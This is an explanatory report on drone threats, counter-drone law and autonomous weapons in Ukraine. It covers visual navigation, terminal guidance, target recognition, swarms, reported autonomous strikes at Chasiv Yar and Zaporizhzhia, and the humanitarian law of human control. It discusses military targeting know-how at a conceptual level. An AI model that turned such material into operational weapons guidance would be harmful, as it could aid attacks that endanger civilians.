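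In late 2024, the FBI received about 5,000 tips about drone sightings in New Jersey and judged fewer than 100 worth pursuing. Publicity leads more people to watch the sky, and at night a witness can't easily tell a small light nearby from a large one far away. A false report can close a runway if the airport has no way to check it, so airports need sensors that can confirm sightings at least as much as they need weapons.

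Drones are used to bring drugs, phones and sometimes weapons to prison cell windows. Prison staff in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before. Nets and stronger window grilles stop many deliveries without the legal difficulties of jamming. The nets are similar to those over Ukrainian roads.

Most drones over stadiums belong to careless hobbyists, but a deliberate attack on a crowd could kill many people. Before the 2026 World Cup, which ran from 11 June to 19 July in the United States, Canada and Mexico, the American government gave the 11 US states hosting matches and the Washington area $250 million for counter-drone equipment and training. Police at large events usually try to find the pilot first, because arresting the pilot does not endanger the crowd.

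### Who may stop a drone

Jamming near an airport can disturb the navigation and radio signals that aircraft rely on, and near a hospital or a crowd it can block emergency calls. Jammed drones, stray bullets and debris from drones that are hit can also fall on people. These risks exist in Ukraine too, but they are easier to justify there because the drones often carry explosives, while those over cities elsewhere in Europe usually carry cameras.

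US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and private jammers are illegal. Until late 2025, Congress had exempted only the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security, each for particular sites and tasks. Local police who saw a drone over a stadium could look for the pilot but had no legal authority to disable the drone.

The defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 gave state and local police and prison services the power to stop a threatening drone, provided that their officers have completed federal training and use approved equipment.

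The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long opposed expanding these powers. Taking control of a drone can mean intercepting its communications without a warrant, and officers could use the power against journalists or protesters who film them. The training rule reduces the risk that an officer will bring down the wrong drone by accident, but not the risk of deliberate misuse.

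| Country | Who could act before | What changed in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Four federal departments | Trained state and local police and prison services gained the power |
| Germany | Mainly the police, with the armed forces limited to support | In autumn 2025 the cabinet approved bills to give the federal police explicit powers and let the armed forces use weapons against drones in an emergency |
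| United Kingdom | Police, who can order a drone to land and, with authorisation, interfere with it | A bill introduced in January 2026 included powers for the armed forces to stop drones that threaten their sites |

Germany's caution comes from its constitution, which restricts what soldiers may do at home. In 2006 its highest court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not sacrifice the passengers. That part of the ruling does not apply to drones, which carry no passengers, but the limits on using the armed forces inside the country still apply. Critics fear that drones will become a reason to loosen those limits for other purposes.

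### The laser at El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, on the Mexican border, but lifted it the next morning after about eight hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the government had dealt with an incursion by drug cartel drones.

News organisations including the Associated Press, citing unnamed officials, gave a different account. They reported that the border agency had borrowed a counter-drone laser from the Pentagon and was using it near the city, and that the FAA closed the airspace because nobody had determined whether the beam was safe for passing aircraft. Some reports added that the crew had fired at a party balloon, believing it was a drone.

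The laser account is more convincing. Cartel drones cross that border often, and the FAA had not closed a whole city's airspace for them before. A planned ten-day ban also fits an unresolved dispute between agencies better than a single incursion. The evidence for the balloon story is weaker because it comes entirely from anonymous sources.

About two weeks later, according to members of Congress, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to the border agency near Fort Hancock, about 80 kilometres from El Paso.

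## How drones find and follow targets without a pilot

Russia and Ukraine both use drones that steer themselves for at least part of a flight, as Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). People call almost all of them "AI drones", but the software can do five different jobs, most of which leave the choice of target to a person.

| Job | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out | Does a person pick the target? |
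|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual navigation | Pictures of the ground and a stored map | Finds the place on the map that matches the pictures | The drone's position | Yes, before launch |
| Following a target | Video and an object the pilot has marked | Finds the same object in each new picture | Steering commands | Yes, during the flight |
| Recognition | Video | Compares shapes with kinds of object it has learned | Labels such as "tank", each with a score | Yes, if a person decides what to do with the labels |
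| Choosing a target | Recognised objects and a rule set by people | Applies the rule | One object to attack | No, people set only the area and the kind of target |
| Coordination | Positions and tasks of several drones | Divides up routes, timing or targets | A plan for each drone | Depends on what the software divides up |

### Finding the way by camera

Visual navigation serves the same purpose as satellite navigation. Software finds the place on its map that best matches the ground below, and the autopilot corrects the course. Between matches, the drone relies on inertial navigation. If the inertial error grew by 100 metres a minute, it would reach 6 kilometres after an hour without a match, but a match every two minutes would keep it to about 200 metres.

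American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already comparing the ground with stored pictures in the 1980s, according to a 2026 study of Russian autonomous weapons by the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology news site AIN. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does the same with a computer unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the job, so the method has spread to cheap drones.

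The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an American visual navigation system made by Vermeer. The half-kilogram box compares the view from two cameras with a three-dimensional map, and works at up to 350 km/h. Several Ukrainian units fit it to long-range drones. Jamming and spoofing don't affect it because it neither sends nor receives a signal. Open water and cloud give it little to match against the map, and Vermeer is developing a version that navigates by the sky instead.

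A drone with only this software flies to the place that someone entered before launch, whether or not the target is still there.

### Following what the pilot has marked

Terminal guidance takes over from the pilot for the last stretch of the flight. With a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, the pilot flies an FPV drone as usual, places a cursor over a vehicle or building on the screen and approves the attack. The software then looks for the marked patch in each new video frame and steers towards it, turning the drone if the vehicle moves.

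Early NORDA modules could guide a drone to a target chosen by the pilot from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2 kilometres. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 400 metres in 14 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72. The longer range leaves less of the flight open to jamming. However, the drone may hit more than a minute after the pilot chose the target, and the pilot cannot call off the attack if the link has failed.

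Software of this kind follows a patch of pixels without having to identify what the patch shows. During a test in western Ukraine, the cursor briefly marked the van the pilot was sitting in as a target he could have locked onto.

### Recognising and choosing targets

Recognition software learns from pictures that people have labelled. It then marks similar shapes in new pictures and gives each a label and a score. The software on the Bumblebee, a quadcopter made by Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones. Pilots told The New York Times that the squares often appear before they notice the object themselves.

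The distance at which drones can find and follow targets without a pilot has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and 2 kilometres in the best conditions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, a six-metre vehicle is about 33 pixels long at 300 metres, 10 at 1 kilometre and 5 at 2 kilometres, so recognition at long range needs a zoom lens.

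A drone that can recognize objects selects its own target only when it acts on the labels it gives them. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did this inside an area a person had drawn on a map. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, trains software to find a fuel tank, a warship or a parked aircraft once a long-range drone has reached the right port or airfield. People choose the location and the type of target, and the software finds the specific target there.

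According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukraine says drones that lost their signal during its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases used AI software to find and strike the aircraft.

X-Drone's founder says his company's quadcopters can also attack soldiers, with or without a person approving the strike. Pilots can cancel an attack that the software has selected, but only while their link to the drone works. It is unclear whether any of these drones has yet hunted people without a pilot. Molfar and AIN argue that a drone that can find and classify a target for an operator to confirm already has everything it needs to attack without confirmation.

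### Why both armies want it

Jamming is the most immediate reason to let software guide a drone. In 2025 a Ukrainian team tried to hit warehouses in Borysivka, a village on the Russian border where a Russian drone crew seemed to have moved in. Jammers stopped one pilot's two attempts with ordinary FPV drones. A second pilot then flew a Bumblebee drone, marked the building and let the software take over. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall, though nobody knows whether it hurt anyone inside.

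Jajcay's records give some idea of how much terminal guidance could help against jamming. Russian jamming stopped 31% of his team's sorties and 43% succeeded, so the success rate among sorties that jamming did not stop was about 62%. If terminal guidance had saved every jammed drone, and those drones had then done as well as the others, the team's overall success rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. The real gain would be smaller, because some drones lose their link before the target is in view.

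Fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, and the technology is much simpler. It has probably made terminal guidance less urgent close to the front. But a fibre-optic drone needs a pilot for its whole flight, and its cable is too short to reach targets such as a refinery 1,000 kilometres away.

Trained pilots are also scarce. Almost every front-line pilot flies one drone at a time, and at common distances more than 20 minutes pass between launch and final approach, so a pilot can make fewer than three attacks an hour. Terminal guidance saves only about a minute per flight, but it reduces the skill required. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. For one person to handle several drones, the software also has to take over the launch and the long flight to the target.

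The third pressure, speed, comes mainly from air defence. A pilot steering an interceptor drone head-on at a jet-powered Shahed has less than four seconds for the last kilometre. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* adds that one operator can deal with only so many targets a minute. If each interception took a pilot five minutes to fly, the pilot could complete 12 an hour. An operator who only had to pick a target and give the order, taking 30 seconds each time, could start 120, although the crew would probably run short of interceptors or good radar tracks first.

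### What is in service, and how often it hits

According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still thought neither army was using AI-enhanced drones at scale. By the end of that year NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules and X-Drone more than 30,000 weapons. Piloted drones were still far more common, however, and caused most of the wounds.

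Growth was faster in 2026. In September, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, but it did not give the January figure. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes Swift Beat's larger fixed-wing Hornet attacking Russian supply lines. According to its brochure, the Hornet has a range of more than 145 kilometres and carries about 5 kilograms.

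Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a guidance module called TFL-1. In July the military approved the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone that carries the module. Once the pilot locks on to a target, the drone can finish the attack without a communication link, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026).

The published hit rates come from very different kinds of evidence:

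| Drones | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones steered by hand, one team, 2024–25 | 43% of sorties succeeded | The team's own records |
| Drones without autonomous navigation, to 2024 | 10 to 20% | Interviews with officers and makers |
| Drones with autonomous navigation, to 2024 | 70 to 80% | The same interviews |
| Bumblebee, early 2025 | "Over 70-percent" direct hits | The maker's brochure |
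| Merops interceptor drone, 2025 | Up to 95% | Statement by Mykhailo Fedorov |

The interview figures are only rough evidence that the software works. CSIS says they show that the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That is right if the success rate without the software is 20%, but if it is 10%, reaching the same final rate would be at least a sevenfold increase. Many of the people interviewed make or sell such systems, and Ukrainian forces often count a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as good enough.

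Jajcay's 43% is a stricter measure than Bumblebee's 70% because it excludes hits where the drone did not explode. Counting those hits, his team reached about 53%. The brochure may also leave out drones lost before the software took over. If a fifth of Bumblebees were lost that way and 70% of the rest hit their targets, the rate for all flights would be 56%, only slightly better than that of Jajcay's pilots. But Bumblebee teams fly important missions against well-protected targets, so matching his pilots' rate would still be an achievement.

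In April 2025, two Bumblebee drones hit a Russian armoured vehicle that was driving with a jammer and so much anti-drone covering that it looked like a porcupine. The first did not stop the vehicle, but the second immobilised it.

The Ministry of Defence gave seven drone makers the same task in a 2026 test. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts.

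A system with a hit probability of p has a 3p² − 2p³ chance of passing. One that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 75% of the time would pass 84% of the time. Six of the seven companies passed, which fits a hit rate of around 75% and is in line with the other claims, but seven companies with three attempts each are too few to confirm that rate. The published test also doesn't mention jamming, decoys or other traffic.

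### Interceptors that guide themselves

In July 2026 the Ukrainian company F-Drones showed LITAVR, which RBC-Ukraine called the world's first fully autonomous copter-type interceptor. After the operator presses "Start", it takes off, chases the target and locks on to it without a pilot, using coordinates from a radar. A few hundred metres from the target, it slows down, follows it and waits for the operator to press "Intercept".

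LITAVR therefore automates the flying and leaves the decision to a person. F-Drones says it has a range of up to 65 kilometres and a ceiling above 9 kilometres, high enough to reach the newest jet-powered Shaheds. The interceptor can easily follow a propeller-driven drone while it waits for the order, but to follow a jet it would have to match the jet's speed. The July film came from field trials, and the company was still planning combat tests.

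A rival system from MaXon Systems has already been used in combat in the Kharkiv region. It automates 95% of its interception cycle, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*. The operator picks a target and gives the order, after which the interceptor flies to the Shahed, recognises it and attacks. The operator can cancel at any time, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026). The 95% measures how much of the work the software does, not how often it succeeds. Fedorov's figure of up to 95% for Merops, which also comes from Schmidt's company, is a hit rate.

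Lange (2026), who tests such systems for weaknesses, is much more sceptical. He writes that most interceptor demonstrations end with few or no target drones brought down, because cheap sensors and hard-to-train software tend to make errors or fail. He gives no figures, but his scepticism fits the fact that Ukraine still employs thousands of interceptor pilots, which it would be unlikely to do if software could already replace them.

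Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster, is working on terminal guidance for interceptors with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Inside Unmanned Systems reported in spring 2026 that the project was not yet in use at scale. Ukraine's main contribution is data. After meeting Palantir's chief executive in May, Fedorov said that companies can train their software on real footage from the war and that Ukraine gets working systems sooner (quoted in The Insider's *General AI*, 2026).

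### Russian systems

Russia's Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones carry a visual-navigation module called Susanin, according to Molfar and AIN. They add that computers of similar power already run Russian terminal guidance, which keeps a drone on a moving target that an operator has marked. Conflict Armament Research, a private group that examines captured weapons, has also found AI-enhanced systems in downed Russian drones, evidence that doesn't rely on either army's claims.

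It is harder to establish whether Russian drones also choose targets. Ukrainian intelligence reports that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can, and LB.ua reports that debris from a Molniya that killed three people at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026 suggested the same. Russia has a clear military motive, because it cannot steer a drone far behind the front without Starlink or a chain of relays, and a drone with programmed coordinates can only hit stationary targets. A drone with software that searches an area could also attack moving trains and lorries.

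None of this shows that the drones are accurate. The seemingly random hits on Kyiv suggest that image matching may guide a drone to the city but not to a particular building.

### Where the software goes wrong

A captain who introduces new technology in Ukraine's Khartia brigade, and other technicians who work with these weapons, called them brittle and less accurate than drones flown by skilled pilots. This assessment and the 70 to 80% figures can both be true, because software can be more accurate than an average pilot whose video is breaking up but less accurate than a very good pilot with a clear link.

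Many systems do not work in the dark. The first Bumblebees, for example, had no night camera. The Fourth Law now offers a drone with a thermal camera, according to 24 Канал, but thermal images contain less detail for recognising targets.

Tracking software is more likely to lose its target against a cluttered background. NORDA's test had a single car on open farmland, in daylight, with nothing blocking the view. On a real road, the target may pass behind a tree just as a similar vehicle comes out on the other side. The software may then start following the wrong vehicle, and the drone would attack it just as accurately.

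Recognition can also fail abruptly outside the conditions it was trained for, as the neural network in Bezick and Sahin's event-camera tests did with distant drones. Those tests involved spotting drones, so their error rates do not apply to tanks or trucks. They are more relevant to interceptors, which also have to spot drones.

Ukrainian companies also train small models on small sets of pictures, because such models run on cheap onboard computers and are quick to update. But a new kind of vehicle, or an old one with a new cage on top, may not resemble anything in the set. The software therefore needs a constant supply of new pictures from the front, according to CSIS.

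The evidence on camouflage and decoys is mixed. CSIS says the software can identify targets despite both, yet lists camouflaged targets among the problems that have slowed its use. A developer at The Fourth Law told WhoWhatWhy that its system could tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. That may well be true of decoys the system has encountered before, but a new one poses the same problem as any other unfamiliar object.

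A drone's small computer also limits how many pictures it can analyse each second. At ten pictures a second, an attack drone flying at 100 km/h moves about 3 metres between pictures, and an interceptor and a jet approaching each other at a combined 950 km/h get about 26 metres closer. A larger model might recognise more, but it would analyse fewer pictures a second on the same computer.

Even a fixed error rate can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones:

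| Trucks in the area | Military trucks marked | Civilian trucks marked | Civilian share of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 10 civilian | 9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 10 military, 100 civilian | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| 10 military, 1,000 civilian | 9 | 50 | 85% |

A test on an empty range provides very little information about the last row. Close to the front, where few civilians still drive, the software might work well enough to help a pilot. But on a busy road far behind the front, most of the trucks it marked would be the wrong ones.

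Molfar and AIN warn that an attacker may accept an error rate of even 25%, because large numbers of drones make up for it. If each of four drones has a 75% chance of finding the right target, and their errors are independent, at least one will find it 99.6% of the time. But on average one of the four will go after something else. Drones with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so all four could attack the wrong object.

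Published hit rates do not measure the danger of a drone striking the wrong target. A drone that locks on to a bus and hits it counts as a miss, just like one that misses a tank and lands in a field.

### Swarms

Drones in a swarm exchange information and divide the work among themselves. A mass Shahed raid does not meet that definition, because the drones arrive together only because people planned their routes that way. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov complains that such raids are routinely called swarms. Some Gerans carry mesh modems, which bring them closer to being a swarm, but relaying a pilot's commands is not the same as dividing targets among themselves.

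Some systems let one person manage a group of drones. Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, can launch dozens of drones, fly them to a chosen point and keep them hovering there. In a training session that The New York Times watched, pilots practised with five, then took over each drone by hand for the attack. Pilots therefore don't have to steer for most of the 20-minute flight, as they would with terminal guidance alone.

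The Khartia brigade has used several drones together in real attacks, but people coordinated them. In one attack on a Russian howitzer in a log-roofed bunker, one Bumblebee set fire to the camouflage net and a second broke the roof. An ordinary FPV drone then flew inside, and a third Bumblebee scattered small mines around the site. The strikes came no more than two minutes apart, and the brigade has repeated the method many times.

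Tests have gone further. In Maryland in 2026, an operator from the company Auterion marked five points on a picture of an old tank and pressed one button. Five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each to its own point, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026). The operator, however, had decided how to divide the target among them. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026) describes another American demonstration, in which Altius-700 drones launched from a helicopter found targets and exchanged data with one another.

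In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) argue that Ukraine already uses swarm systems in combat and that NATO must catch up quickly. The best public evidence of this combat use is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Soldiers had used it in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. They set the target area and approved the strike, and the drones determined among themselves which would attack and when.

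That is a very small swarm. It goes beyond the small-scale experiments that CSIS found at the end of 2024, but falls far short of dozens of drones finding targets and dividing them up with nobody in charge. No public evidence shows that happening in combat. Larger swarms also have to exchange more messages. Unless the drones can keep working when those messages stop, jammers once again have a radio link to attack.

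## Human control and the law on autonomous weapons

Software on a cheap drone can already find a target and steer the drone into it. Whether armies may also let the software choose the target is a matter of law and policy. Two cases that became public in the summer of 2026 suggest that both sides in Ukraine have already let it do so. In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on such weapons, but they failed to agree to start negotiations.

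### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack and attacking. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only after a person approves the target. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch.

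| Case | What people decide | What software decides | Can anyone stop it? | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot marks a truck, then terminal guidance takes over | This truck, now | How to steer | Only while the link works | In the loop |
| A crew releases an interceptor drone against anything in a box of sky | The box, the time and the rule that everything in it is hostile | Which object to attack | Only if an operator is watching over a working link | On the loop with a link, out of it without one |
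| A crew sends a drone without a link to search a district for military vehicles | The district, the time and the kinds of target | Which object to attack, and when | No | Out of the loop |

A pilot who marks a truck has chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon even if it then loses its link to the pilot. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the truck.

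A supervising operator may also have little control over an attack. If an interceptor and a jet-powered Shahed approach each other at a combined 950 km/h and the software picks its target from 2 kilometres away, the operator has less than eight seconds to notice a mistake and stop the attack. An operator watching five interceptors at once has about a second and a half for each. Someone who approves an attack every 30 seconds is in the loop, but may do little more than confirm what the software suggests.

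The size of the area, the length of the search and the number of civilians nearby therefore matter as much as how a weapon is labelled. A drone that hunts warships unsupervised in an empty stretch of sea may be less dangerous than one whose operator hurriedly approves targets in a town.

The draft definition in the UN talks also depends on who selects the target. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The drone that searches a district fits this description, but the one whose pilot marks a truck does not. The interceptor is harder to classify because it selects its own target but was not designed to kill anyone.

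### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which their software searched for targets by itself, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. They sent back no video and took no commands.

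The test became public only in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who supplied the technology, described it to *New Scientist*. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

Nobody saw the attacks, so the Ukrainians had to infer the results from piloted drones they later sent over the area. They concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two deaths, while dev.ua mentions several.

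People chose the area, the moment of launch and the rule that the drones should attack whatever they found, and the software then selected the particular soldiers and the truck. The information people had used to choose the area was at least ten minutes old when the software began to search.

The evidence for all this is thin and comes from one man, who makes and sells drones. Gerald Mako of Cambridge University writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Ukraine has not confirmed the test and probably never will. A later reconnaissance flight can find bodies and a wrecked truck, but in a sector under constant shelling it cannot establish what hit them, or whether one of the soldiers was wounded or trying to surrender. Even if three different drones hit the three known targets, the other seven crashed, missed or struck something nobody has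 reported.

The account is still plausible, because Ukrainian companies were already making drones that could recognise targets and steer into them. Kokhanovskyy described a one-off test, and one academic concluded that it must have shown that drones fight better with a human in the loop. That might explain why Ukraine did not adopt the method widely, but so might the country's official policy against it.

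The first such attack may have come earlier, in Libya in 2020. UN investigators reported in 2021 that weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had pursued retreating fighters there, but they did not establish that a drone had killed anyone without an operator.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya attack drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack in August. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

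The table sets out the evidence, mainly from summaries in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A camera but no antenna for an operator's signals | Ukrainian investigators | No pilot steered the drone |
| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | Ukrainian air defence officials | No pilot steered any of them |
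| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run recognition software | Ukrainian investigators; reporters photographed the same module in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the type | The drone could have recognised targets |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian experts, who could read the module because Russia had not encrypted it | The drone navigated by camera |
| Code that listed the kinds of object to attack | The same experts | The software chose the final target |

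The first four items are also consistent with a drone that navigated to a fixed point by camera without selecting a target. Only the code indicates that the software selected a target, and the public has only the Ukrainian experts' account of what the code contained. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

Other evidence makes the Ukrainian account more likely. Ukraine had recovered similar drones before the attack and says Russia had been testing them over Zaporizhzhia since May. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, the Ukrainian news site DSnews.ua reported Serhiy Beskrestnov's warning that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas against the city in large numbers.

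Russian operators chose the target, a petrol station in a city, as well as the route and the time. Whoever trained the software chose the kinds of object it would attack. The software then picked which object to hit, which investigators believe was the station's propane tanks, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the deaths as the first that Russia is believed to have inflicted without a human in the loop. That is a fair description of the last stage of the flight, but not of the decision to attack the station.

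The three victims died because the drone flew into a wall, not because its software mistook them for a target. A Shahed on a programmed route could also have hit the wall, but a pilot might have seen the building in time, or noticed the people below and turned away. The case is good evidence that Russia uses such weapons over cities, but it does not show how often their software picks the wrong target.

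### What the law already requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. If in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian. They may not attack anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.
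- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to check the target, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be civilian or the expected harm turns out to be excessive.

These duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out an attack. They do not forbid every weapon that its crew cannot recall after launch, since many missiles cannot be recalled either. But the longer a weapon searches for a target by itself, the more the situation can change after a person's last chance to check it.

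A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It becomes a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action, for example by fuelling army vehicles, and if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Before launch, whoever sent the Molniya to Zaporizhzhia had to judge whether the station met that test and estimate how many civilians would be there when the drone arrived. The published descriptions of the software mention recognising propane tanks but not counting people nearby.

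Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to determine, before using a new weapon, whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine belong to the protocol, and the United States reviews its weapons even though it does not belong. States do not have to publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia reviewed the autonomous Molniya or what it concluded.

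Software makes these reviews harder. If lawyers approve a drone that recognises tanks and an update a month later lets it recognise people too, the review no longer covers the weapon the army is using. Mako points out that American rules for buying and maintaining weapons have the same weakness, because officials wrote them for equipment that changes slowly.

### American and Ukrainian policy

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Mako writes that under current American concepts a human keeps the final decision to attack, though that may be a description of practice rather than of the directive.

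The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. It exempts some defensive weapons from this extra review, including those that protect bases and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. A supervised interceptor guarding a base would probably be exempt, while a drone that searches a district would not.

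Mako still treated the 2023 version as current in August 2026. He wanted the Pentagon to add a memorandum stating when commanders may take humans out of the loop, especially where jamming cuts the link. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

Ukraine officially has no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Mako reports that Ukraine bans AI from the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this would outlaw the terminal guidance modules that Ukraine buys by the thousand and openly tests. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on drones that autonomously target humans in the final stage, which fits Ukraine's practice better. Neither report cites the law or order behind the ban.

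The policy may be changing. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. It adds that no deaths from those attacks had been reported by late August. The tests might comply with the narrower version of the ban if they involve only vehicles and equipment, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that Ukraine has no such weapons.

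### Drones against drones

Supporters of autonomous interceptors argue that the most serious objection to autonomous weapons is that software decides to kill a person. An attack drone has no one aboard, and destroying it protects the people below. Letting software choose which drone to ram therefore seems to avoid the objection.

This argument assumes that everything in the box of sky is a drone. Ukraine hunts Shaheds with helicopters, training aircraft and ultralights, some of which fly at about the same height and speed as their targets. Human crews already shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake, as Kuwaiti air defences did with three American F-15Es. The argument is convincing if a commander reduces this risk by keeping crewed aircraft out of the box and setting the software to attack only objects that both look and move like a Shahed.

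Critics reply that autonomy developed for defensive weapons will spread to offensive ones. Autonomous interceptors and autonomous attack drones both need a camera, a small computer, recognition software and a guidance program, so an army that has built one has most of what it needs to build the other.

The Jetson Orin supports this argument. It is a civilian part that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian intelligence says it has found one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, in addition to the Molniya. The Insider reports that markings on the missile's module show it was made in March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted such exports. Nvidia denies selling the modules in Russia but says that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each one.

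An army would still have to retrain an interceptor drone's software before the drone could attack soldiers or trucks, but both sides have plenty of video from the front to train it on. An inspector could not tell from the outside whether a drone had been retrained, and a software update could quickly remove any restriction on its targets.

Controls on parts will therefore not confine autonomy to defence. Giving up autonomous interceptors would not solve the problem either, since an enemy could still build attack drones from the same parts. A rule about which targets software may choose addresses the danger more directly, though other countries would find it hard to check compliance.

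### Accuracy and judgement

Russia told other governments in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to prevent. Software can keep steering a drone toward its target after the pilot's video breaks up, which can keep it from hitting something else nearby.

Evidence from Ukraine supports the point about steering. But most published hit rates come from drones whose pilots had already marked the target, so they do not measure how well software chooses targets, especially among civilian traffic.

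A more accurate weapon can do more total harm if it makes attacks easier. Suppose 1,000 attacks by pilots hit the wrong target 10% of the time, and software halves that rate but lets the army attack three times as often. The number of wrong targets hit would rise from 100 to 150.

Human control does not guarantee that civilians will be safe either. Most of the short-range drones that have killed civilians in Ukraine presumably had a pilot watching the target on video. A pilot can decide to attack a civilian, while software that recognises only tanks should leave people on foot alone. This is a good reason to limit software to targeting equipment that only armies use, but it does not justify letting software choose targets among people or ordinary trucks.

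Other critics argue that the legal rules of distinction and proportionality require judgement about a situation, while today's recognition software sorts shapes into classes. A rifleman, a medic and a soldier with raised hands may all be labelled "person", and no label shows how much civilian harm destroying a fuel tank would justify. These critics conclude that software left to make such judgements will sometimes attack unlawfully.

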